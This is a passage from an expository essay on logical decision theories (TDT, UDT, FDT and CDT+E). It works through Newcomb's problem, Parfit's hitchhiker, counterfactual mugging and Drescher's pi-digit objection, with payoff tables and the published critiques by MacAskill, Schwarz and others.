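You also have to estimate q, and past agreement can be misleading. Suppose you and your partner each cooperate in 90% of games. Even if your choices are independent, they will match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of games, so an agreement rate of 82% is no evidence of a link. A rate of 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%, which suggests a q of 0.5. With c at 0.9, the threshold for q is 48.7%, so cooperating is only slightly better, with an expected payoff of 2.85 compared with 2.80 for defecting.

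Even this extra agreement might come from something other than similar reasoning. Perhaps both players cooperate less in bad weather. The weather would then be a common cause, like the gene in the gum case, and a player who knows the weather should leave it out of q.

### Predictors that go by crude signs

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Most ways of predicting someone's choice don't involve running anything like that person's algorithm. For example, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, the predictor would only need to know where the player comes from. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes, and so would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it. The objection applies equally to TDT,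 and even more to CDT+E, which requires a proof.

Suppose 90% of Scots take one box, 90% of the English take both, and the predictor fills the box only for Scots. A Scottish player who knows this knows her box is full. Two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and TDT recommends it. So does EDT, because her nationality already tells her what the predictor did and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Two-boxing seems right here, so the case is not a good objection to TDT.

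If she doesn't know the predictor's method, she should assign probabilities to the possibilities, perhaps 95% that it goes by nationality or some other crude sign and 5% that it works through her reasoning. A q of 5% is fifty times the threshold, so TDT and the probabilistic version of CDT+E both recommend one-boxing. MacAskill's objection applies fully only to the published form of CDT+E, or to an agent who is almost certain that the predictor uses a crude method.

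MacAskill also mentions a predictor that knows how the player acted in the past. This predictor may have seen the output of her algorithm without running it. If she has faced the same problem before with the same goals and relevant beliefs, her earlier choice came from the same computation. Her logical node then has an arrow to that choice, which has an arrow to the forecast, so TDT can recommend one-boxing.

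In another of his examples, the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favourite colour and that she will find it hard to leave the box behind. Here the predictor influences the choice. TDT gives no reason to draw an arrow from her logical node to the forecast, unless the predictor also worked out how she would respond to the paint.

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied in comments on MacAskill's post that it's not clear one should take one box against such weak prediction methods. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. A defender of FDT can recommend two-boxing in problems that are only evidential.

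He adds that even a forecast based on nationality might depend slightly on the player's reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale partly explains why they take both boxes. If one of them supposes that she reasons differently, she may have to suppose the same of the others who read it. This would matter only if the predictor's forecast for Scots were close to changing. If the predictor goes by the majority, another 10% taking one box would change the forecast if 45% of Scots already do, but not if only 30% do.

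MacAskill objects that accepting two-boxing in these cases removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair point against anyone persuaded by the predictor's record alone, who is reasoning as an evidentialist. But the argument from the two calculators supports one-boxing only when the forecast depends on the result of the agent's own computation. Demski admits that the theory leads to two-boxing more often than he would like.

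### From a statistical regularity to a prediction

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, so a theory that treats them differently must change its advice abruptly somewhere. In the first of his two examples, a physical condition such as a brain lesion causes both a tendency to one-box and money in the box, and FDT recommends two-boxing. If another agent instead looks at the lesion and puts the money in the box accordingly, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing, because an agent is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the agent's involvement should change the recommendation.

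The presence of another agent need not matter under TDT. TDT recommends two-boxing in both versions because arrows run from the lesion to the box, whether or not they pass through another agent, and no arrow runs from the player's logical node to the lesion. The recommendation changes only if the other agent works out the result of the player's reasoning, and a sophisticated observer who merely checks for a lesion doesn't do this.

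In MacAskill's second example, the physical condition gradually grows more complex until it is effectively a predictor that models the player. At some step, a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski answers that any theory that maximizes expected value has such switching points. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse their order, and nobody considers this a flaw in expected utility.

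His answer works if the values themselves change gradually. They do in the probabilistic version of CDT+E, but not in the published version. The table shows the expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing.

| Probability q that the predictor's decision follows Andy's | CDT+E with probabilities | CDT+E as published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | $0 | −$1,000 |
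| 50% | $499,000 | −$1,000 |
| 99% | $989,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100%, with a proof | $999,000 | $999,000 |

In the middle column, the recommendation switches at 0.1%, where the two options are equally good, so a mistake there costs almost nothing. In the last column, the advantage of one-boxing jumps by a million dollars when Andy finds a proof. MacAskill's objection is therefore strong against CDT+E as published. TDT avoids the jump if whoever builds the graph lets the arrow's strength vary.

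However, the reply is incomplete because q represents Andy's uncertainty about the predictor. Even if he knows exactly what each process in the series does, and one of them shares only half the steps of his reasoning, he still has to judge how likely that process would have been to give a different result if his own reasoning had. The values change gradually along the series only if this likelihood does. That seems plausible, but neither theory has a formula for the likelihood.

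### Two calculators with different signs

MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If a minus sign means the same thing on both, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, so the two run different algorithms. But if a minus sign on the foreign one means that a number is positive, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

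MacAskill thinks that only our choice of interpretation settles the matter. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation. FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of the simulation's symbols and two-boxing under another.

The example is a problem for a theory that looks for identical outputs. Papers defending FDT sometimes describe it this way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains subjunctive dependence as a relation between several implementations of the same mathematical function, which are supposed to have identical results. CDT+E likewise defines entanglement with an equals sign, so an agent that reads the foreign minus sign literally would find no match.

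A causal graph with a logical node can handle the two calculators without settling which interpretation of the minus sign is right. Suppose both multiply 678 by 987. If the ordinary calculator displays 669186, the foreign one will display −669186. The node for the product needs an arrow to each display, and the function on the arrow to the foreign display adds a minus sign. Similarly, a simulation might print "both" whenever Andy would take one box. Andy only needs to know which printout leads the predictor to put a million dollars in the box, and that physical fact doesn't depend on the interpretation. CDT+E could do the same by accepting a proof that one output is a fixed translation of the other.

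MacAskill raises a more difficult version of the problem. Most accounts of physical computation require a mapping between the states of a physical process and the steps of the computation it carries out. Such mappings are easy to find, so a single process may carry out many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to correspond to the agent's algorithm. An agent that supposed its algorithm gave a different output would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to its choice.

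Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such cases, and considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also argues that people need facts about computation for other purposes. For example, anyone who thinks an organism's suffering depends on the computations in its brain must assume there is a fact about which computations occur there. This argument shows that the problem is not unique to FDT, but doesn't solve it.

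The inspection test from Yudkowsky's calculator example helps rule out the most artificial mappings. Even after examining both calculators completely, you can still use one's display to predict the other's. A mapping between Andy's reasoning and the economy fails this test if constructing it requires looking up what the economy did, because learning Andy's choice would then not help predict the economy. The test depends on what an observer has worked out, so it doesn't provide the objective fact that MacAskill asks for. But a decision theory already relies on the agent's own probabilities, and it may not need anything more objective.

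### How many other decisions change

In a further objection, Schwarz asks whether an agent, when it supposes that FDT recommends an action in one problem, may hold fixed what FDT recommends in others. If it may not, the agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

The question of which answers to hold fixed is especially relevant to imperfect copies. Suppose the predictor simulates Andy with $1,001 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, which is a slightly different problem. If Andy holds his answer to that problem fixed, his real choice has no connection to the forecast, and he should take both boxes. That would be absurd, because a one-dollar difference should not affect his reasoning. But if he supposes that all his other answers change too, he has to consider the effects on every problem he has ever faced.

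The first difficulty is that the two decisions don't share a logical node under TDT's definition of a computation, because the two amounts are different inputs. Yudkowsky can treat the extra dollar as an irrelevant detail, like the colour of the walls, and draw a noisy arrow from Andy's node to the forecast, but then someone has to judge how strong that arrow is.

CDT+E comes closer to the second difficulty. It counts the amounts in the boxes as beliefs, so the two Andys are entangled whatever the amounts are. This gives the right answer when the amounts differ by a dollar, but the wrong one for the deceived copy that expects $2,000,000. In both theories, someone has to judge which differences between two situations would affect the decision, and proving that the programs match does not settle this.

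## When the agent already knows what happened

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the opaque box contains. In some related problems, the agent learns the result of the forecast before choosing. EDT's answer changes in these cases, because a choice can't be evidence about something the agent already knows. The answers of TDT and CDT+E depend on whether the agent holds the known fact fixed while scoring its options or works out what would have happened if its decision had been different.

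### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case of this kind. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a ride into town in return for $1,000, which the agent must withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is selfish, and paying will have no later benefits. It is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

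Under both CDT and EDT, the agent refuses to pay. In CDT, this is because paying can't affect a ride that is over. In EDT, it is because the agent already knows it is in town, so paying is evidence only that it will be $1,000 poorer. Both theories assign −$1,000 to paying and $0 to refusing. An agent that foresees this while still in the desert can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it there.

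A TDT agent pays the driver. As *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains, it recalculates everything downstream of its logical node N, including facts it already knows. Here N is the output of the agent's computation when it finds itself in town. An arrow runs from N to the driver's forecast, and another runs from the forecast to the ride. So when the agent supposes that N is "refuse", it also supposes that the driver probably left it behind, even though it is standing at the cash machine.

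- do(N = pay): 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- do(N = refuse): 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

The agent doesn't need to have promised anything. Yudkowsky says the agent would pay even if it hadn't known about the forecast at the time, as long as the driver can show that the forecast was reasonably accurate and not a guess.

The second calculation oddly scores refusing almost entirely by cases in which the agent never reaches town and so never gets the chance to refuse. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises this point about a blackmail case and rightly concludes that the theory can't be asking what would happen if the agent performed the act. A TDT agent asks what would happen if its computation returned "refuse" for the input "in town", and that supposition can be true of an agent that dies in the desert.

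### Does the hitchhiker problem "trivially fall" to CDT+E?

According to the CDT+E proposal, the hitchhiker problem "trivially falls" to the same reasoning as Newcomb's problem, provided the agent keeps a model of past events. This claim is too hasty, because the agent needs three things before it will pay.

A CDT+E agent needs a program to compare with its own. Parfit's driver reads faces, so the agent will find no proof of entanglement and will refuse to pay, as under CDT. If the driver instead simulates the agent, the simulated agent has to believe that it is already in town. Simulating the agent making its promise in the desert would not be enough, because promising and paying are different decisions.

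The agent also needs a rule for facts it already knows. CDT doesn't need one because a CDT agent sets only its present action, whose effects all lie in the future. A CDT+E agent also sets the simulation's choice, and one effect of that choice is the ride the agent remembers. If the agent holds the ride fixed, it refuses to pay because refusing saves it $1,000, but if it recalculates whether it got the ride based on the choice it is considering, it pays.

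Under the proposal, entangled agents should choose the best outcome among worlds where they all decide alike. With a perfect driver, no such world contains both a simulation that refuses and an agent that got a ride, so an agent that knows it is in town can only consider paying. But if the driver misreads the simulation 1% of the time, an agent that refuses could still have been given a ride, so an agent that holds the ride fixed will refuse. The proviso about past events suggests that the agent is meant to recalculate the ride rather than hold it fixed, in which case the proposal's claim is correct for a driver who runs a simulation.

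### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing that both boxes are full. The agent sees that the $1,000,000 is in the second box.

CDT takes both boxes, as before. EDT now does too, because the agent can see that the box is full, so its choice is no further evidence about the contents. If the predictor takes into account whether the agent wears a blindfold, a blindfolded EDT agent will one-box and expect $990,000. Without the blindfold it will two-box and expect only $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because they think a rational agent should never expect to be worse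 off for learning something.

When the boxes are transparent, a TDT agent recalculates the contents of the box and leaves the $1,000 behind. The CDT+E proposal doesn't cover this case, but its agent would one-box under the same conditions in which it would pay the driver.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker problem, and the numbers support this claim if the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the second one empty.

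| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride, refuse | $0 | Full, two-box | $1,001,000 |
| Ride, pay | −$1,000 | Full, one-box | $1,000,000 |
| No ride | −$1,000,000 | Empty, two-box | $1,000 |

Each value on the right is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the highest expected utility, so a theory that recommends paying the driver should also recommend leaving the $1,000.

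Even so, many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on death in one case and visible money in the other, and that cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which intuition we should give up. A causal theorist can say that people pay the driver out of gratitude, which the problem rules out by making the agent selfish. Schwarz would take both transparent boxes. He argues that because you can see the million, it doesn't matter what the box would have held if your theory had recommended something else.

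### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which the agent is asked for money and knows that paying will gain it nothing. A trustworthy predictor tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It asks you for $100 and says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

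Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying simply costs $100.

CDT and EDT both refuse at that point, although both would have agreed to the deal beforehand, as *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin toss.

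Sources disagree about what TDT recommends in counterfactual mugging. In July 2009, Yudkowsky discussed a version with a payment of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000. He thought the agent should pay, but said he had no general theory that gave this answer. One reader was surprised because he or she had been sure that TDT already covered the case. The abstract of Yudkowsky's 2010 paper claims solutions to Newcomb's problem, Solomon's problem and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but doesn't mention counterfactual mugging. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. In another online discussion, a participant assumed that TDT refuses to pay, because paying can't improve the agent's real situation.

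Yudkowsky's 2009 formula supports the last of these readings. The prize depends on both the forecast and the coin. An arrow runs from N to the forecast but not to the coin, so the agent recalculates the forecast for each possible output and keeps the coin at tails. A forecast of "pay" earns nothing on tails, so paying scores −$100 and refusing scores $0. The hitchhiker pays under the same formula because the ride, unlike the coin, is downstream of N.

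According to the wiki, Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the problem recurs, because paying now makes a later prize more likely. The recurring problem is different from Nesov's. If the predictor takes past behaviour into account, paying now causes more favourable predictions later, and CDT would then seem to recommend paying too, as the wiki notes.

### The two answers of CDT+E

The CDT+E proposal uses a prize of $1,000, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 before the toss. The agent's graph has three decision nodes:

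- the real agent, which the predictor asks for $100
- the predictor's forecast of that agent
- an imagined agent that receives $1,000 because the coin landed heads

Under ordinary, or weak, entanglement, the first two nodes match because they involve the same decision. The third involves a different one, so it is not in the class. The agent considers only nodes where paying loses money, so it refuses to pay.

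Strong entanglement compares programs across all decisions, so the class includes all three nodes. The agent chooses a list of actions for the class, in which the first two nodes pay $100 and the third receives $1,000. According to the paper, this list gives the class its highest profit, so the agent pays.

Recognizing the third node as a copy is not enough to produce this answer. If the agent updates on tails, the probability that anyone receives $1,000 falls to zero, and the best list has the real agent keep its $100. The strong version pays only if the agent also keeps the coin at even odds after seeing tails, or if it counts an imaginary copy's winnings as its own, and the paper mentions neither step.

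Strong entanglement also leads to worse results in other games, because a single difference in taste, such as the one over chocolate, means two agents no longer match. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two such agents would both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

### Updateless decision theory

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent pays because it chooses without first updating on its observations. Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. The agent regards the world as a larger program that calls S, or as several possible programs with different weights. For each possible output, it works out how all these programs would run if S returned that output for X, including the programs that X seems to rule out. It then returns the output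 with the best weighted result.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are as follows.

| S's answer when it sees tails | Balance on tails | Balance on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is the same $4,950 as before the toss. An agent that has seen tails still averages over both columns, because its answer to the input "tails" also affects what happens on heads. Even with an imperfect predictor, paying is better whenever paying raises the probability of a forecast of "pay" by more than one percentage point.

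An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one at a time and states the probability that the next ball is red. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. After drawing one red ball, the agent should say 4/9, as if it had updated. It gives that answer only when the first ball is red, so the answer doesn't affect its score when the first ball is white. UDT differs from ordinary updating only if an answer given in one situation affects the results in another, as when someone predicts the answer.

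### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original algorithm chooses an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses a policy before it receives any input. For every policy f, it calculates

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X).

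Drescher's original version of the transparent boxes shows why this can matter. Yudkowsky describes a predictor that fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box whether the box appears full or empty. There are four policies. With a 1% error rate, their expected values in the two versions are:

| Policy | Predictor asks only about a full box | Predictor asks about both cases |
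|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box only if full | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| One-box only if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In Drescher's version, the best policy is to always one-box, even though the agent will take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind in the rare case where the predictor errs. An agent that considers one input at a time might never find this policy. If it assumes that it two-boxes whether the box is full or empty, changing its answer for a full box lowers its expected value from $11,000 to $10,990, and changing its answer for an empty box lowers it to $10,010. Changing both answers together raises it to $990,000.

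However, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses two blackmail cases to show that choosing policies is not enough by itself. In one, a researcher can predict an agent's behavior from its source code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the agent seems sure to pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays. A CDT agent that chose its policy before the researcher obtained its code would refuse, because a policy of refusing would cause the researcher not to release the virus.

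In the second case, the researcher forecasts from an old copy of the code, made before the agent could change its policy. The agent's choice then has no causal effect on the forecast, so a causal agent pays even if it chooses among policies. A UDT agent refuses because it also assumes, as a TDT agent does, that every copy of a computation returns the same output. Soares and Fallenstein call this the second of UDT's two ideas. They trace the first, choosing policies instead of actions, to earlier work by philosophers including David Gauthier.

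The next table compares what each theory does with the facts the agent has observed.

| Theory | Ride or full box | Coin | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes, full | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Held fixed | Held fixed | Refuse | Two-box | Refuse |
| TDT, 2009 formula | Recalculated | Held fixed | Pay | One-box | Refuse |
| CDT+E, weak | Not specified | Held fixed | Pay if it recalculates | One-box if it recalculates | Refuse |
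| CDT+E, strong | Not specified | Not specified | Pay if it recalculates | One-box if it recalculates | Pay, according to its authors |
| UDT | Recalculated | Kept at even odds | Pay | One-box | Pay |

The entries for CDT+E assume that the predictor or driver runs a matching program.

### Paying for a prize that will never come

The main objection to UDT is that its agent hands over $100 for a benefit it knows it will never receive. Nesov strengthens the objection in a postscript by supposing that the coin is deterministic and was always going to land tails. The heads case then exists only in the predictor's calculations. A co-author of CDT+E said in the discussion under the proposal that paying in these circumstances felt like an outright loss.

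A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* answered that you should want to be the kind of person who pays, since such people have an even chance of winning $10,000. Another replied that the toss is already over, so paying now can't give you that chance. Both are right, the first about the situation before the toss and the second about the situation after it. They disagree about whether a plan that was best before the toss gives you a reason to act after it. Both accept the calculation of $4,950, so it can't settle the disagreement.

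Another comparison makes paying seem more natural. Suppose a lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably repay the friend. But you have an ongoing relationship with the friend and want to encourage similar favours, and neither is true of a predictor you will never meet again.

Some people defend paying by questioning whether you know that the coin landed tails. If the predictor forecasts your answer by simulating you, you might be the simulation, run because the coin actually landed heads. Paying would then win $10,000 for the real you. Even a CDT agent would value paying at $4,950 if it cared about the real version's money and thought the two possibilities equally likely. But this defense implies that the predictor told the simulation something false, and it fails if the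 predictor can forecast your answer without running a conscious copy, whereas UDT pays whether or not there is such a copy.

One online participant proposed a symmetric game. However the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and it pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. This doesn't show that you should ignore what you know about the coin, because TDT also recommends paying if you reason the same way on both sides and your answers therefore share a logical node. To distinguish the theories, another participant suggested making the two decisions different by asking for $200 on one side.

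UDT's answer also depends on which predictors the agent considered possible before it observed anything. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega even after meeting Nesov's predictor, because it still chooses its policy using its original probabilities. It has to defend those probabilities, and Dai's theory doesn't include a way to choose them.

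*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes UDT as giving weight to every possible universe and never revising those weights. These include universes that the agent would ordinarily recognize as logically impossible, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3. Suppose the predictor uses that digit instead of a coin and would have paid you if it had been 3. You know the digit is 1, but UDT, so described, can still recommend paying. Someone who supports paying after an ordinary coin toss could reasonably reject paying here, but would then need to say which facts an agent may use and which it must ignore.

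*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations but explaining them as cooperation with one's past self. On this account, the agent would now do better to refuse, and its reason to pay is that its earlier self would have wanted it to. This avoids the strange claim that a prize on heads is a reason to pay on tails. It also makes the advice easier to reject, because someone who feels no obligation to an earlier self, especially one that had never heard of the game, has no reason to pay the $100.

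## Where the logical nodes and their links come from

Every calculation so far has started from a finished graph, which already specified that Andy's choice and the forecast share a parent, or that the predictor's machinery contains a program to compare with Andy's. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* tells the agent to factor its uncertainty into a causal graph with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, and assumes the agent can do this. CDT+E starts from a graph whose decision nodes are already written as functions. Neither proposal gives a procedure for constructing such a graph from a description of the world.

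Building one involves three tasks:

- Recognition: noticing that some part of the physical world carries out a particular computation.
- Dependence: deciding which other computations to treat as changing when the agent's own output changes.
- Counterfactuals: working out what else would be true if a computation returned an output that it does not in fact return.

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. Someone who has inspected a calculator may know that it is multiplying 678 by 987 without knowing what the world would be like if the product were different.

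### From molecules to decisions

Soares and Fallenstein point out that recognition is already a problem for CDT. CDT needs a single node for the agent's action, but an accurate description of a machine contains transistors, and none of them is "the action". Replacing the transistors with one node makes the graph manageable but loses information. Suppose some choices require more computation than others, and the machine overheats if it computes too much. The simplified graph leaves out the parts that cause the overheating. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary of an agent that runs on several machines at once.

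The builder of a graph with logical nodes must also separate an algorithm from the hardware that runs it, then find every other place where the same algorithm runs, even if it is written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguised. The matching test in CDT+E helps only once there are two programs to compare, and it can miss equivalent programs that are written differently.

### A link to the digits of pi

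Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means in TDT for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that D depends on C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output, given what we have and haven't worked out. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher showed that this definition creates links that should not exist.

His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor runs an infallible simulation to find out whether the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. It also picks a position very far into the digits of pi and computes whether the digit there is zero. It puts in the million if the agent would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both. The agent knows the rule and the position but can't compute the digit, so it thinks a zero is 10% likely.

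| Simulation | Digit | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Not zero | Full |
| One-box | Zero | Empty |
| Two-box | Not zero | Empty |
| Two-box | Zero | Full |

The agent sees a full box, which rules out the two middle rows. If its computation returns "one-box", the digit is not zero, and if it returns "two-box", the digit is zero. Both inferences are sound and give the agent new information about the digit, so the digit depends on its decision in Yudkowsky's sense. Drescher concluded that a TDT agent with a strong enough preference for a zero would two-box to get one, even though nobody can choose the digits of pi.

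The agent would make this mistake even if it had no interest in pi. If the digit changes along with the decision, the box stays full under both suppositions, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If the digit's probability instead stays at 10%, supposing "one-box" gives a 90% chance of a full box and supposing "two-box" gives a 10% chance. For an agent that takes both boxes whenever it finds the second one empty, the scores are:

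| Treatment of the digit | One-box if full | Two-box if full |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the decision | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Stays at 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 |

To defend the answer in the last row, Drescher imagined many players, each with their own digit. About a tenth of the one-boxers have a zero, and so do about a tenth of the two-boxers, but 90% of the one-boxers get the million and only 10% of the two-boxers do. A reader objected that every two-boxer who sees a full box has a zero, so anyone looking at a full box could join that group by two-boxing. This argument counts only players who have already seen a full box, so it leaves out the 90% of two-boxers who found the box empty. All versions with transparent boxes raise the question of whether to leave those players out.

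### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky called this an unfinished part of the theory and suggested two ways to repair it. One was to build a graph showing which mathematical facts make which others true. The agent could then see that its decision and the digit together determine whether the box is full, but that its decision does not determine the digit.

He doubted this idea because the agent's decision is just as fixed as the digit, and changing either one makes the model inconsistent. Ordinary logic also doesn't determine which way the arrows point. An earthquake sets off a burglar alarm and not the reverse, but in logic "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". Another participant in the discussion expected such a graph to be infinite and full of loops.

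Yudkowsky preferred to treat facts that the agent learns by observation differently from facts that it learns by mathematical reasoning. Seeing the money is the agent's only basis for knowing that exactly one condition holds. The graph should therefore have arrows from the simulation and the digit to the contents of the box, and setting N should change the contents but not the digit.

Drescher doubted that the distinction was sound. If a computer proves a theorem and displays the result, someone who reads the screen learns a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object. TDT presumably needs to use such facts. But then the predictor could simulate the whole universe, deduce that the box is full, and tell the agent this as a mathematical result. The agent could infer the digit from that result without looking at the box.

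In the same discussion, Yudkowsky proposed a rule that seems to handle both cases. For the agent's decision to control something else, the correlation between them must not come from a process that has already computed the decision. Suppose a predictor truthfully tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor may have found the match by simulating you and reading the paper. Cooperating would not change what is on the paper. But if you prove that your program and another agree before anyone has run either, you can treat the other program's choice as depending on yours. The rule therefore allows the theorem prover's result if the prover did not run the agent, but excludes the simulation of the universe, which did run the agent.

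CDT+E satisfies this rule implicitly. The agent learns of a match by comparing code, and a digit of pi never enters the agent's class because it is not a decision node. The drawback is that the agent recognizes no dependence weaker than a match.

Drescher's remaining objection was that the rule might be circular. To apply it, the agent must know which observations already depend on its decision, but the rule is supposed to define that dependence. Yudkowsky could only hope that the rule was a special case of something more elegant.

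UDT avoids this particular mistake because it chooses before using the observation that the box is full. Without that observation, the agent's decision gives no evidence about the digit. But UDT still has to know what would happen for each output the agent's program could return.

### An opponent who usually copies you

Drescher also asked why we would still need a causal graph if we could say how one mathematical fact would affect another, since we could then ask directly whether one-boxing leads to a million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalize UDT both with a graph and without one.

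In the graphical version, the agent has a graph with causal and logical connections and a node for its own algorithm. It sets that node to each policy in turn, lets the change spread through the graph, and chooses the policy with the best result. As with TDT, the hard part is getting the graph.

Their example is an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3, and the other player gets 0. The expected values are:

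- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

A person can easily draw the right graph, in which the opponent's action has arrows from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. But a procedure that searches the world for exact copies of the agent would miss this opponent and leave its action unconnected to the agent's algorithm, so the agent would defect.

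One could write a special rule for programs that refer to the agent and sometimes reverse its answer, but it would not cover opponents who act on only a rough model of the agent, or whose algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for finding these links or for deciding how a change should spread along them.

### Searching for proofs

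The version without a graph treats the environment as a program that computes an outcome and the agent as a program A that computes a policy. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through the policies and returns the first policy π for which it finds a proof of

A = π → outcome = o

The arrow here means "if ... then", and the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

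When a researcher with a virus uses an old copy of the agent's code to predict its response to blackmail, the possible outcomes are $0 without blackmail, −$100 million if the agent pays, and −$150 million if it is blackmailed and refuses. The search starts with $0. It finds no proof that paying leads to $0, because a researcher who foresees payment will release the virus. It does find a proof that refusing leads to $0, because the old copy refuses too and the researcher then has no reason to release the virus, so the agent refuses.

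This approach needs no separate method for recognition or dependence, because any proof that refusing leads to 0 already identifies the copy in the environment and shows how its answer affects the researcher. No real computer could run the search, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not to write a usable program. They consider the search's reliance on proofs of definite outcomes a more serious problem, because such proofs may not exist if the environment is partly random or contains other agents that search for proofs about this agent.

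Even when the proofs exist, being better at predicting can leave an agent with the smaller share. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both receive nothing. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, so it writes 1 and receives $1, while the human receives $9.

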